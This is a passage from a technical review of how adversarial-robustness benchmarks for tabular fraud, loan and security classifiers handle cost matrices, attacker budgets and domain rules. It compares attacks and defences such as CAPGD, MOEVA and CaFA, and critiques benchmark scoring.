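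To tell whether A is worse than B, the bank only has to know which error is the worst, not the exact dollar amounts. A is worse whenever accepting a takeover does more harm than either of the other two errors in the table. Judging how much worse one error is than another can be hard. Hartnett and colleagues point out, for example, the difficulty of saying whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

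### Experiments with cost matrices

Zhang and Evans used the matrix to train image classifiers as well as to score them. Their training method minimises

average loss on unaltered images + α · Σ_y [average over class y of log(1 + Σⱼ C(y, j) · exp(−J(x, j)))].

J(x, j) is a guaranteed lower bound on the true class's lead in score over class j under any change within an L∞ budget. The penalty grows as this lead shrinks, and α sets its weight. A zero in the matrix removes class j from the sum, so the penalty gives the model no protection against a change of prediction to class j.

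The baseline network was trained to resist all changes of predicted class equally. The table shows cost-sensitive robust error on handwritten digits (ε = 0.2) and small colour photographs (ε = 2/255).

| Harmful flips | Baseline | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs of digits | 11.14% | 7.02% |
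| Any even digit misread | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| Frog classified as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog classified as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

These figures include every image for which the method couldn't rule out a harmful flip, so they are upper bounds, unlike error rates measured with actual attacks.

Improvements were generally larger when fewer flips counted as harmful. In another test, loosely based on a forger altering the amount on a cheque, only changes to a larger digit counted as harmful, and the cost was the square of the difference. Reading a 1 as a 9 therefore had a cost of 64, compared with 1 for reading it as a 2. Cost-sensitive training cut the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947. The cost matrix may not explain all of these gains, because the new method also has a separate term for ordinary accuracy and a tuned weight α, and the baseline has neither.

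Hartnett and colleagues compared ordinary targeted attacks with one designed to raise the defender's expected penalty for errors. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of a large photograph collection into 100 sensitive and 900 insensitive ones. Predicting an insensitive class for a sensitive image carried a penalty of 200, and every other error carried a penalty between 1 and 5.

They also tested predicting the most likely class, as is usual, and predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the average cost.

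| Attack | Most likely class | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% / 6.47 | 61.2% / 2.38 |
| Targeted at random classes | 57.0% / 8.44 | 41.4% / 2.94 |
| Designed to raise cost | 60.1% / 13.94 | 49.2% / 3.50 |

The cost-raising attack caused fewer errors than the random-target attack but more harm, so a benchmark based on robust accuracy would have ranked it as weaker. These attacks took only ten steps. With more steps, the cost-raising attack became less harmful relative to the others against the lowest-cost classifier, but it remained far more harmful against the usual kind of classifier.

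With two classes, choosing the lowest expected cost just moves the decision threshold. If a missed fraud costs $200 and a blocked genuine payment costs $10, the bank should block a payment when its probability of fraud exceeds

10 / (10 + 200) ≈ 0.048.

The fraudster in the earlier example would then have to lower the fraud score from 0.80 to below 0.048 instead of below 0.50. None of the purchases in that example lowers it below 0.45. The bank can therefore make attacks more expensive without retraining the detector, but it will block many more genuine payments.

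Zhang and Evans' certification method works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the approach to larger ones. Randomised smoothing is the majority vote over noisy copies of an input that Erdemir and colleagues also used. If the correct class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change with an L2 size below

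(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The cost-sensitive version replaces the runner-up with the most common harmful class.

Suppose that, with σ = 0.5, a takeover gets 70% of the votes for takeover, 25% for card test and 5% for legitimate payment. The standard radius is 0.30. If the bank only cares about takeovers being classified as legitimate, the radius is 0.54. With two classes the radii are the same, because the only wrong class is also the runner-up. A typical fraud detector has two classes, so it would gain nothing from the new radius, though it could still benefit from cost-sensitive training.

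For one pair of classes in the small photographs, Xin and colleagues certified 93.5% of the images with 80.9% overall accuracy, while Zhang and Evans' method certified 92.4% with only 61.2% accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, with a missed malignant lesion weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the new training method had a robust cost of 1.17, compared with 1.41 for the best alternative, but it detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack. All these experiments used images and Lp budgets, so none combined a cost matrix with realistic prices for changing the input.

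### Which errors do benchmarks count?

The tabular benchmarks don't publish cost matrices, but each one implies a matrix through its choice of which flips to count.

| Benchmark and measure | Flips that count | Implied cost matrix |
|---|---|---|
| TabularBench | from the critical class to the other class | a single 1 |
| TabAttackBench | from the correct class to any other | 1 for every error |
| AURORA, misclassification rate | any change of prediction | 1 for every change from the model's earlier prediction |
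| AURORA, attack success rate | into a chosen class | 1s in a single column |

TabularBench attacks only phishing addresses, rejected loans, malware, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients who die. Its main list of datasets gives "expected survival" as the output to flip for the patients, but its appendix lists patients who don't survive as the target. The scores are consistent with the appendix, because TabTransformer's reported accuracy of 75.5% equals its detection rate for death, the rarer outcome.

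Attacking only one class makes sense for security but is more debatable in intensive care. A patient wrongly expected to survive may get too little attention, and a patient wrongly expected to die may be denied treatment or take resources from someone else. TabularBench treats this second error as harmless. It also treats every bad loan as equally harmful, whatever its size.

TabAttackBench counts an attack as successful if it causes any wrong prediction, such as moving a low-risk borrower into the medium-risk or high-risk class. He et al. chose these untargeted attacks because they take less computation and because any error can disrupt a real system. But a borrower has no reason to try to look riskier. Counting all errors is reasonable for comparing attack algorithms, which is the benchmark's main purpose, but it can misrepresent a model's security. Suppose an attack flips the model's predictions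 for 475 of 950 legitimate payments and 5 of 50 fraudulent ones. The success rate is 48%, although only 10% of the frauds got through.

AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, runs each of its five attack methods in an untargeted and a targeted form. Its misclassification rate is the share of predictions that change, whatever the true classes are, so a fraud that the model missed before the attack but catches afterwards also counts as a misclassification. The attack success rate is the share of altered records that end up in the chosen class. For a bank, that class would be "legitimate", and the test should leave out payments that are already in it.

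AURORA also reports how many records move from each class to every other class. The bank could multiply these counts by the entries in its cost matrix to estimate the total harm. The starting classes are the model's predictions, though, so the bank would first have to replace them with the true classes.

### When the same flip is worth $200 or $2,000

Even a full cost matrix has only one number for each pair of classes. A $200 fraud and a $2,000 fraud that both pass as legitimate count as the same change of class, so they get the same cost. The bank could use an average, but that would hide the fact that a detector stops small frauds and lets large ones through.

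Kireev and colleagues instead give each record its own value. The gain g is what a successful attack brings the attacker, and the utility u is what remains after paying for the changes:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least a chosen margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, this gives a separate budget for each record:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x) = g(x) − τ

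An attacker who only wants to break even (τ = 0) will spend up to the full value of the payment. One who wants a profit will spend less and ignore small payments.

| Payment | Budget at τ = $0 | Budget at τ = $100 | Budget at τ = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | none | none |
| $200 | $200 | $100 | none |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,500 |

A test with a fixed budget of $10 can therefore pass a model that is safe for $20 payments but not for $2,000 ones. In research on strategic classification, where people adapt their behaviour to a classifier, the gain is typically +1 or −1 depending on the decision, so this gain has the same limitation as a cost matrix.

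The gain was the transaction amount in IEEE-CIS and the loan size in HomeCredit. In TwitterBot it was the account's number of followers, which Kireev and colleagues compare with prices in dollars, in effect valuing each follower at $1. With break-even budgets, their greedy search succeeded on 56.2% of IEEE-CIS records, about the same as with a fixed budget of $30. On TwitterBot it succeeded on 21.6%, compared with 80.2% with a fixed budget of $1,000. The 21.6% figure depends heavily on the assumed value of a follower.

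The attacker's gain can differ from the defender's harm. A thief may sell $200 worth of stolen goods for $80, while the bank refunds the $200 and pays for the investigation. An applicant who lies to get a loan but repays it gains the loan without harming the lender. The defender needs to know the gain to predict which attacks are worth carrying out, and the harm to decide which of those attacks matter most.

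Kireev and colleagues suggest that the gain can also account for the risk of being caught. If a fraudster has a 10% chance of losing equipment worth $300, the expected loss is $30, so a $200 payment is worth $170.

To include every profitable attack, the defender must use an upper bound on the gain, for the same reason that it must use lower bounds on costs. It must also assume a margin no higher than the attacker's. The transaction amount can be less than the true gain, for example if one accepted payment makes the bank trust the card for later ones.

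### Training against attackers who want a profit

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet to resist two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every record, while a utility-bounded attacker's budget for record x is g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the minimum profit the attacker will accept. The researchers tested each defence against both kinds of attacker.

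On IEEE-CIS, attacks on models with utility-bounded training succeeded only when the attacker would accept less profit than the margin used in training. The pattern on HomeCredit was similar but less clear. Models trained with margins below $500,000 didn't fully stop attackers who wanted more profit than the training margin. At a margin of $1 million, the attack success rate fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

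The price list for HomeCredit helps explain why such large margins worked. Changing every feature except income and the outside credit scores costs about $4,340. With a $300,000 margin, an attacker can spend up to $300,000 altering the application for a $600,000 loan, which is enough for almost any change. Training against that attacker leaves the model with little information it can safely use. With an $800,000 margin, loans smaller than the margin get no protection, and most larger ones are protected against nearly everything. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of defending only the largest loans than of matching each loan's protection to its value.

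Cost-bounded training did worse when the attacker was after profit. It helped on IEEE-CIS but made little difference on HomeCredit, where a training budget of $4,000 left the attacker with a higher average profit than against a model with no defence. A fixed budget gives no extra weight to large loans, so the model can get better at resisting attacks on small loans while staying vulnerable on large ones, where the most money is at stake.

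The rise in average profit can be misleading because the average covers only successful attacks. If an attacker wins nine loans of $100,000 and one of $1 million, the average is $190,000. A defence that blocks the nine small loans raises the average to $1 million but cuts the total from $1.9 million to $1 million. A better measure would divide the total profit by the number of records attacked.

Utility-bounded training also improved resistance to cost-bounded attackers on both datasets, although cost-bounded training did better for small budgets and utility-bounded training was better only for the largest. Utility-bounded training consistently left profit-seeking attackers less profit than cost-bounded training did for the same accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. That advice is based on two datasets and one type of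 network, and they acknowledge that the defender still has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

### Can an attack change its own gain?

The budget g(x) − τ is valid only if the attack leaves the gain unchanged. Kireev and colleagues ensure this in their main experiments by not letting the attacker change the transaction amount. The attacker can change only features such as the device or email address, which don't affect what a payment is worth. But real fraudsters choose how much to charge to a stolen card, and a smaller payment may be less suspicious.

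Suppose the invented bank would accept the fraudster's payment if only the amount changed, from $200 to $120. Lowering the amount costs nothing up front and leaves a profit of $120. Buying the older account for $24 and keeping the full amount leaves $176, so the fraudster would still prefer to buy the account. If the bank accepted several $120 payments in a row, the smaller amount would be better, but a benchmark that attacks one record at a time can't detect this.

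When the gain can change, the condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) − τ,

so the budget depends on the altered record as well as the original.

Kireev and colleagues tested this case on IEEE-CIS by letting the attacker change the amount, at a price of $1 for every $1 increase. The results for undefended models barely changed, and cost-bounded training showed the same trends as before. Utility-bounded training still made the models more robust than no defence, but stricter training no longer reliably gave better protection. Some models trained with large margins resisted attacks better than models trained with small ones, probably because the training assumed a fixed gain. The paper's main text states that dropping this assumption doesn't significantly affect the results, but it did affect them for utility-bounded training, the defence the paper recommends.

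The price used in this test also rules out the obvious attack of raising the payment amount. If each extra dollar costs the attacker a dollar, raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 adds $1,800 to both the gain and the cost, so the profit stays the same. A thief using someone else's card doesn't pay that $1,800, so it would all be extra profit if the detector accepted the payment.

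## Which altered records could exist, and which fields can the attacker change?

A fraudster can choose how much to charge to a stolen card but can't set the bank's risk score. No payment, fraudulent or not, can come from a device that is part Android phone and part iPhone. How a benchmark applies these two limits can affect its results as much as the model being tested. In one experiment, changing how they were applied raised the average number of successful attacks on the same networks from about four to more than 2,800.

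### Kinds of domain rule

A domain rule is a condition that every genuine record should satisfy.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Value range | A network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes |
| Valid category | A loan has exactly one term |
| Inequality between fields | A borrower's open credit accounts can't outnumber all the accounts the borrower has ever had |
| Exact formula | A loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term |

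For a loan of L dollars at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the formula is

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and changes nothing else, the record no longer satisfies the instalment formula, because the instalment should now be $298.93. Small changes usually still satisfy ranges and inequalities, but an attack that changes each field separately will nearly always break an exact formula.

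In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) turn each rule into a penalty that measures how badly a record breaks it. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. If two rules must both hold, their penalties are added, and if either one is enough, the smaller penalty counts. A borrower's record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, and a record that satisfies every rule has a penalty of 0.

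A gradient attack can subtract the penalty from the loss it is trying to raise. It can also repair a formula by overwriting the field on the left-hand side. On credit data, the gradient attacks of Simonetto and colleagues satisfied all five equality rules every time, while their evolutionary search satisfied two of those rules in only 31.7% and 8.2% of its records. Their repair works only for equalities with a single field on one side, and they describe repairing inequalities and more complex equalities as an open problem.

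### Feasibility and capability

Feasibility is about whether a record could exist. Capability is about whether this attacker could produce it.

| Change to the payment (invented example) | Could the record exist? | Does the fraudster control the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Account age from 365 to 730 days | yes | yes, by buying another account |
| Risk score from 40 to 35 | yes | no |
| Device 90% Android, 10% iPhone | no | yes |
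| Risk score from 40 to 140 | no | no |

Only the first change is a realistic attack. Benchmarks usually represent the attacker's capability as a mask, a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each feature that must stay fixed. The attack multiplies every proposed change by the mask. In TabularBench's botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues let the attacker change 432 of the 756 features. In the credit data, they fix the 19 features that the lender controls.

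A mask treats every change as either free or impossible, so it can't represent a change that is possible but expensive. Kireev and colleagues, for example, set the cost of improving an outside credit score at $10,000 per step. A mask also can't specify that a field may only increase or only decrease. A botnet operator can open more connections but can't undo those already made. Traffic with fewer connections could exist, but this attacker can't produce it from the existing traffic, so the botnet data need a separate rule that compares the altered record with the original.

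When a field is calculated from other fields, the test has to recalculate it instead of freezing it. For example, a borrower doesn't set the instalment, but asking for a smaller loan changes it. If testers freeze the instalment because the lender calculates it, and also enforce the formula, the borrower can no longer change the loan amount without changing another input to the formula.

### Four ways to apply the rules

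*FraudBench* tests the effect of changing the treatment of the rules while keeping the data, model, attack and budget the same. It uses four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Fraud or default | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | none, because the fields are anonymous |
| IEEE-CIS | online payment fraud | 590,540 | 3.5% | valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
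| LCLD | loan default | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | instalment formula, inequalities, valid term |
| Sparkov | simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | valid categories, value ranges |

The three model families are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (a tree-based model that is common in banking) and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of both with those of logistic regression. The main attack is CAPGD, the gradient part of TabularBench's attack, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1. The team ran each test with three random seeds, under up to four protocols:

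- **No rules.** The attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtering.** The attack ignores the rules, and a checker then rejects the records that break them.
- **Repair.** After each step, the attack restores the rules, either by recalculating the instalment or by setting the largest column of a categorical field to 1 and the others to 0.
- **Repair and mask.** The attack also leaves alone every field that the attacker can't change.

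The table gives results for the undefended neural network. Average precision measures how well the network ranks fraud or default records above legitimate ones. A feasible flip is a record whose prediction changes and that satisfies all the checker's rules.

| Dataset | Protocol | Average precision | Records that satisfy the rules | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | no rules | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
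| LCLD | filtering | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| LCLD | repair | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| LCLD | repair and mask | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | no rules | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| IEEE-CIS | filtering | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| IEEE-CIS | repair | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | repair and mask | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | no rules | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| Sparkov | filtering | 0.626 | 100% | 0 |
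| Sparkov | repair | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Sparkov | repair and mask | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

On CCFD, which has no rules to apply, filtering makes no difference.

The Lending Club results (LCLD) show that filtering is a poor test because it can make a vulnerable network look almost perfectly safe. About four successful attacks remained after filtering, but only because the attack did not keep the instalment consistent. An attack that kept it consistent found more than 2,000 feasible flips with the same budget.

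Average precision doesn't show this difference. If a fifth of the records are defaults, the worst possible ranking, with every default below every sound loan, still scores about 0.11. The network already scores that low without any rules, so its score can't fall further under the other protocols.

The filtered scores are also easy to misread. According to the paper, filtering discards the records that break a rule. On IEEE-CIS that would leave no records to score, yet the reported average precision is 0.433, the same as without an attack. The software probably replaces each discarded record with the original, as TabularBench does. This would also explain why only 99.8% of the filtered Lending Club records satisfy the rules, since a few genuine loans may break them.

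Based on the stated sampling, the test sets hold about 26,800 loans and 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments. If the team attacked all of them, the largest flip counts are about 11% of the loans and 0.8% of the payments. Any change of prediction counts as a flip, so the totals can include sound loans that the attack made the model classify as defaults, which no borrower would want.

### Why the mask has opposite effects

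Adding the mask raises the number of feasible flips on Lending Club and cuts it to almost zero on IEEE-CIS. Dividing the number of feasible flips by the share of flips that were feasible gives the approximate total number of flips, which helps explain the difference.

| Dataset and protocol | All flips | Share feasible | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, repair | about 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
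| LCLD, repair and mask | about 2,832 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair | about 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, repair and mask | about 4 | 100% | 4.3 |

A mask prevents some changes that would fool the model, but also some that would break rules. On Lending Club, the attack flips as many predictions with the mask as without it, so the fields a borrower controls are enough to fool the network. The repair fixes only the instalment, so without the mask the attack can still break other rules, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. The mask presumably freezes those fields, because they come from credit bureaus, and all the flips are then feasible.

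On IEEE-CIS, the mask removes nearly all the flips. *FraudBench* concludes that the network relies mainly on fields the fraudster can't change. This may be right, but the way the benchmark repairs categories suggests another explanation.

### The repair appears to freeze every category

*FraudBench* standardises the numeric fields and one-hot encodes the categorical ones. With a budget ε of 0.1, an attack can lower the original category's column from 1 to no less than 0.9 and raise any other column from 0 to no more than 0.1. The repair then sets the largest column to 1, which always restores the original category. The same happens for any ε below 0.5. This is an inference from the encoding and the formulas in the paper, which doesn't mention the effect. If it is correct, the repair protocols never change a category on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov, even in fields that the mask leaves open.

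That matters most for IEEE-CIS, because many of the things a card fraudster can change are categories. The 30-cent attack by Kireev and colleagues, which succeeded on about 45% of records in this dataset, changed only the device type and email domain. In *FraudBench*, an attacker limited by the mask can change only the remaining numeric fields, by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, which at the invented bank would be $25 on a payment. The 4.3 feasible flips may therefore reflect the budget, which *FraudBench* calls only a stress test, more than the fraudster's capability.

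The Sparkov results fit this reading. Restoring the categories raises average precision from 0.005 to 0.440, so most of the damage in the test without rules probably came from fractional categories. On IEEE-CIS, repair alone barely helps the network (0.075 to 0.079), so changing the numeric fields was enough for the attack to succeed until the mask blocked those changes.

The Lending Club count of 2,832 may include records that could not exist. The repair listed for this dataset recalculates only the instalment, and the only category rule named in the paper concerns the loan term. If the checker ignores other categories, it would accept a loan whose purpose is 90% debt consolidation and 10% car purchase. Each step also runs the repair after the budget check, so the recalculated instalment can fall outside the budget.

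Raising ε above 0.5 would let the attack change categorical fields, but it would also let every numeric field move by more than half a standard deviation. The attack instead needs a separate step that tries switching a field from one category to another, as the greedy search by Kireev and colleagues does.

### Rankings and defences in FraudBench

Filtering can also change which model looks best. The comparison of all three model families used Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random and needs no gradient. Each cell shows average precision first without rules and then after filtering.

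| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network is the best of the three models without rules and the worst after filtering. On Lending Club, XGBoost is the best without rules and the ensemble is the best after filtering. Neither ranking is a good guide to which model a bank should choose, because the test without rules counts impossible records and the filtered test barely tests robustness. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered data, so the filtered ranking probably just shows which model is more accurate when nobody attacks it.

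The team ran Square Attack without repair or a mask, so they never tested XGBoost against an attack that respects the rules. A partial check with another black-box method, HopSkipJump, lowered XGBoost's average precision on CCFD to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. But under the stated sampling, the CCFD test set has only about ten frauds, so scores on it vary widely between seeds.

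With repair and the mask, adversarial training raised the network's average precision under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. On the first two datasets, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack (0.308 and 0.433). Either the training improved the network in general, or the attack was too weak to find its remaining errors.

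The ensemble scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS under this protocol, which is hard to explain because it scored 0.063 against Square Attack with no rules or mask.

### TabularBench with and without rules

Simonetto and colleagues made a similar comparison for TabularBench. They ran two attacks on each network, one designed to respect the rules and one that ignores them. In both cases, a record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack, so the test with the second attack resembles filtering in *FraudBench*. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for networks with ordinary training.

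| Network | Credit: attack ignores rules | Credit: attack respects rules | Phishing: attack ignores rules | Phishing: attack respects rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

On the credit data, the attack that ignores the rules did not lower any network's accuracy, so that column shows only clean accuracy. RLN stays at 68.3% under that attack but falls to zero under one that follows the rules. On the phishing data, the choice of attack changes the ranking. RLN and TabTransformer rank first and second under the attack that ignores the rules, but fourth and last under the one that follows them.

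Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated in networks with ordinary training. This is too strong for the intensive-care data, where the correlation between the two is 0.62. It rises to 0.91 after adversarial training.

Leaving out the rules can therefore bias a benchmark in either direction. The model looks too weak if impossible records count as successful attacks, as in the Sparkov test without rules, and too strong if they count as failures but the attack isn't designed to avoid them.

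In their 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues also tested attackers who build examples on a substitute model and then try them on the real one. Those who didn't know the domain rules failed completely, and the study concludes that an attacker must know them. But that result depends on the scoring, which assumes that the target system detects every broken rule.

Examples that break the rules can still be useful for training. In the same study, adversarial training that didn't enforce the rules raised RLN's robust accuracy on credit data from 0.1% to 66.1% against an attack that did, but raised VIME's only from 6.6% to 14.7%. Simonetto and colleagues call such training sufficient, but they didn't compare it with training on examples that follow the rules, so the results show only that such training often helps.

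### Mining rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes expert knowledge of each dataset. CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, automatically extracts rules called denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never all be true for a pair of records.

Suppose one of the invented bank's past payments came from a 30-day-old account and had a risk score of 60. A mined rule might state that no payment comes from a newer account and also has a lower risk score. In symbols, for a new payment,

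not (account age < 30 and risk score < 60).

The mining program accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data break it, so that a few faulty records don't hide a useful pattern. CaFA then ranks the rules and keeps the best, favouring short rules with wide support in the data and few exceptions.

CaFA first looks for a record that fools the model and has valid types and categories. If the record breaks a mined rule, CaFA passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. CaFA lets the solver change the fields that appear in the fewest conditions and holds the others fixed. It uses a binary search to find the smallest number of fields that must be changed to repair the record, up to half of all fields. The repair can undo the attack, so the record counts as a success only if the model still gets it wrong afterwards.

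Repair can also make an attack more successful. On phishing data, with rules from an older mining method, 77.7% of CaFA's records were misclassified and satisfied the rules before repair, and 87.6% afterwards. Earlier work had reached at most 60% with the same kind of rules and had concluded that the rules make models harder to attack. The results of Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that the earlier rates were lower because those attacks were poor at satisfying the rules.

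### Are mined rules real?

A mined rule may hold throughout the domain or only in the sample. Ben-Tov and colleagues check for false rules by counting how many genuine test records satisfy all the mined rules. They check for missing rules by breaking a known rule in each of those records and counting how many of the altered records violate a mined rule. The table gives their results on bank-marketing data.

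| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records that pass | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Chosen for CaFA | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Large | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Older mining method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The largest rule set catches every broken record, but it also rejects 86% of genuine customers as impossible. The chosen set still rejects 11.7% of them, and the sets chosen for the census and phishing data reject 15.3% and 4.6% of genuine records. Rare exceptions add up when there are thousands of rules. If the 5,000 rules failed independently, and each wrongly rejected an average of one genuine record in 40,000, together they would reject 11.7% of customers.

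The known rules in this test are also questionable. The team used four rules that two of its members had written for this dataset in earlier work. One states that students are single and no older than 35, and another that administrative staff have a secondary education. Nearly every record satisfies these rules, but a married student of 40 can exist. The share of broken records caught therefore partly measures how well the mined rules reproduce other patterns in the same sample.

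False rules make a model look safer than it is because they exclude attacks that someone could carry out, while missing rules make it look less safe because impossible records count as successful attacks. Yadav and colleagues chose CaFA for their tabular tests because it ensures valid inputs, but it can only ensure that inputs obey the rules it found.

In the CaFA study's small test with 11 hand-edited phishing pages, adding mined rules didn't make the altered records any easier to turn into real pages. The rules covered obvious relations, such as a web address having no more digits than characters, but not subtler ones between proportions of links. Keeping types and categories valid did make this easier, as did changing fewer fields.

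### Would anyone notice a broken rule?

TabularBench's scoring assumes that a monitoring system quarantines any record that breaks a rule. *FraudBench* claims only that a bank can reject such records before they reach the model. Neither tests this on a working system, and whether one would catch these records probably depends on where the altered field comes from.

Some invalid records can't occur because the system that collects the data prevents them. For example, if customers choose their device from a menu on a payment page, nobody can submit a mixture of two devices. If the lender's software calculates the instalment, the borrower can't enter a wrong one. A benchmark is right to count these records as failed attacks even if the bank has no monitor to detect them.

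Fields that people fill in themselves can contain inconsistent values. A loan applicant can claim to be a 60-year-old student or enter an income that doesn't fit the stated job, and the form may accept it. The bank catches the inconsistency only if it has written a check for it. A bank that enforced all of CaFA's mined rules would reject more than one in ten genuine customers in the marketing data. It is therefore unlikely to enforce them all, and an altered record that breaks one of them might be accepted. Silva and colleagues' AURORA discounts invalid records instead of always counting them as failures.

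Simple range checks also offer little protection. *FraudBench* tested a defence that cuts off any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the mean. It gave no reliable benefit, and on IEEE-CIS average precision under attack was lower with the defence (0.367) than without it (0.412). An attack that moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation will seldom push an ordinary value past that limit.

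## How strong must the attacks be, and how should results be scored?

Robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a success for the model, even when the attack was too weak. On TabularBench's credit data, an ordinary RLN network correctly flags 68.3% of the bad loans. Two older attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5 left that figure unchanged. A newer attack with the same budget and the same domain rules cut it to 0.2%.

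### Constrained Adaptive Attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced the two-stage attack that TabularBench uses. The attack starts with a gradient stage, CAPGD, followed by a slower evolutionary search, MOEVA.

An older gradient attack, CPGD, shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule whether or not they raise the loss. CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε and, at set points, halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among records that break a rule.

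MOEVA keeps a population of altered records and produces 100 new ones in each round. It needs the model's output scores but no gradient.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for some of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. BF* is a graph search like the one Kireev and colleagues use, and CAA is the full two-stage attack.

| Dataset and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
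|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was STG on credit data, where BF* did slightly better. On the botnet data, the gradient attacks failed against all five networks, so a benchmark that used only gradient attacks would have rated them all as fully robust.

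The two stages find different errors. Across all the tests, CAPGD fooled the model on 477 records where both MOEVA and BF* failed, and MOEVA fooled it on 953 where the other two failed. A benchmark should therefore count the model as fooled on a record if any attack succeeds. For TabNet on the intensive-care data, averaging the CAPGD and MOEVA scores would give about 12%, but the model withstands both attacks on only 5.3% of the records.

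CAPGD took between one and nine seconds per network on a 32-core machine, MOEVA between 48 and 165, and CAA between 10 and 182. BF* took almost three hours to attack TabNet on the intensive-care data, while CAA took 25 seconds. CAA saves time only when its gradient stage works, so robust models take the longest to test. It was five times as fast as MOEVA against RLN on the credit data, but slower than MOEVA against every network on the botnet data.

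### How long should the search run?

Simonetto and colleagues also tried searches shorter and longer than TabularBench's 100 rounds, with the budget fixed at 0.5.

| Dataset and network | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
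| Phishing, STG | 64.5% | 58.0% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |

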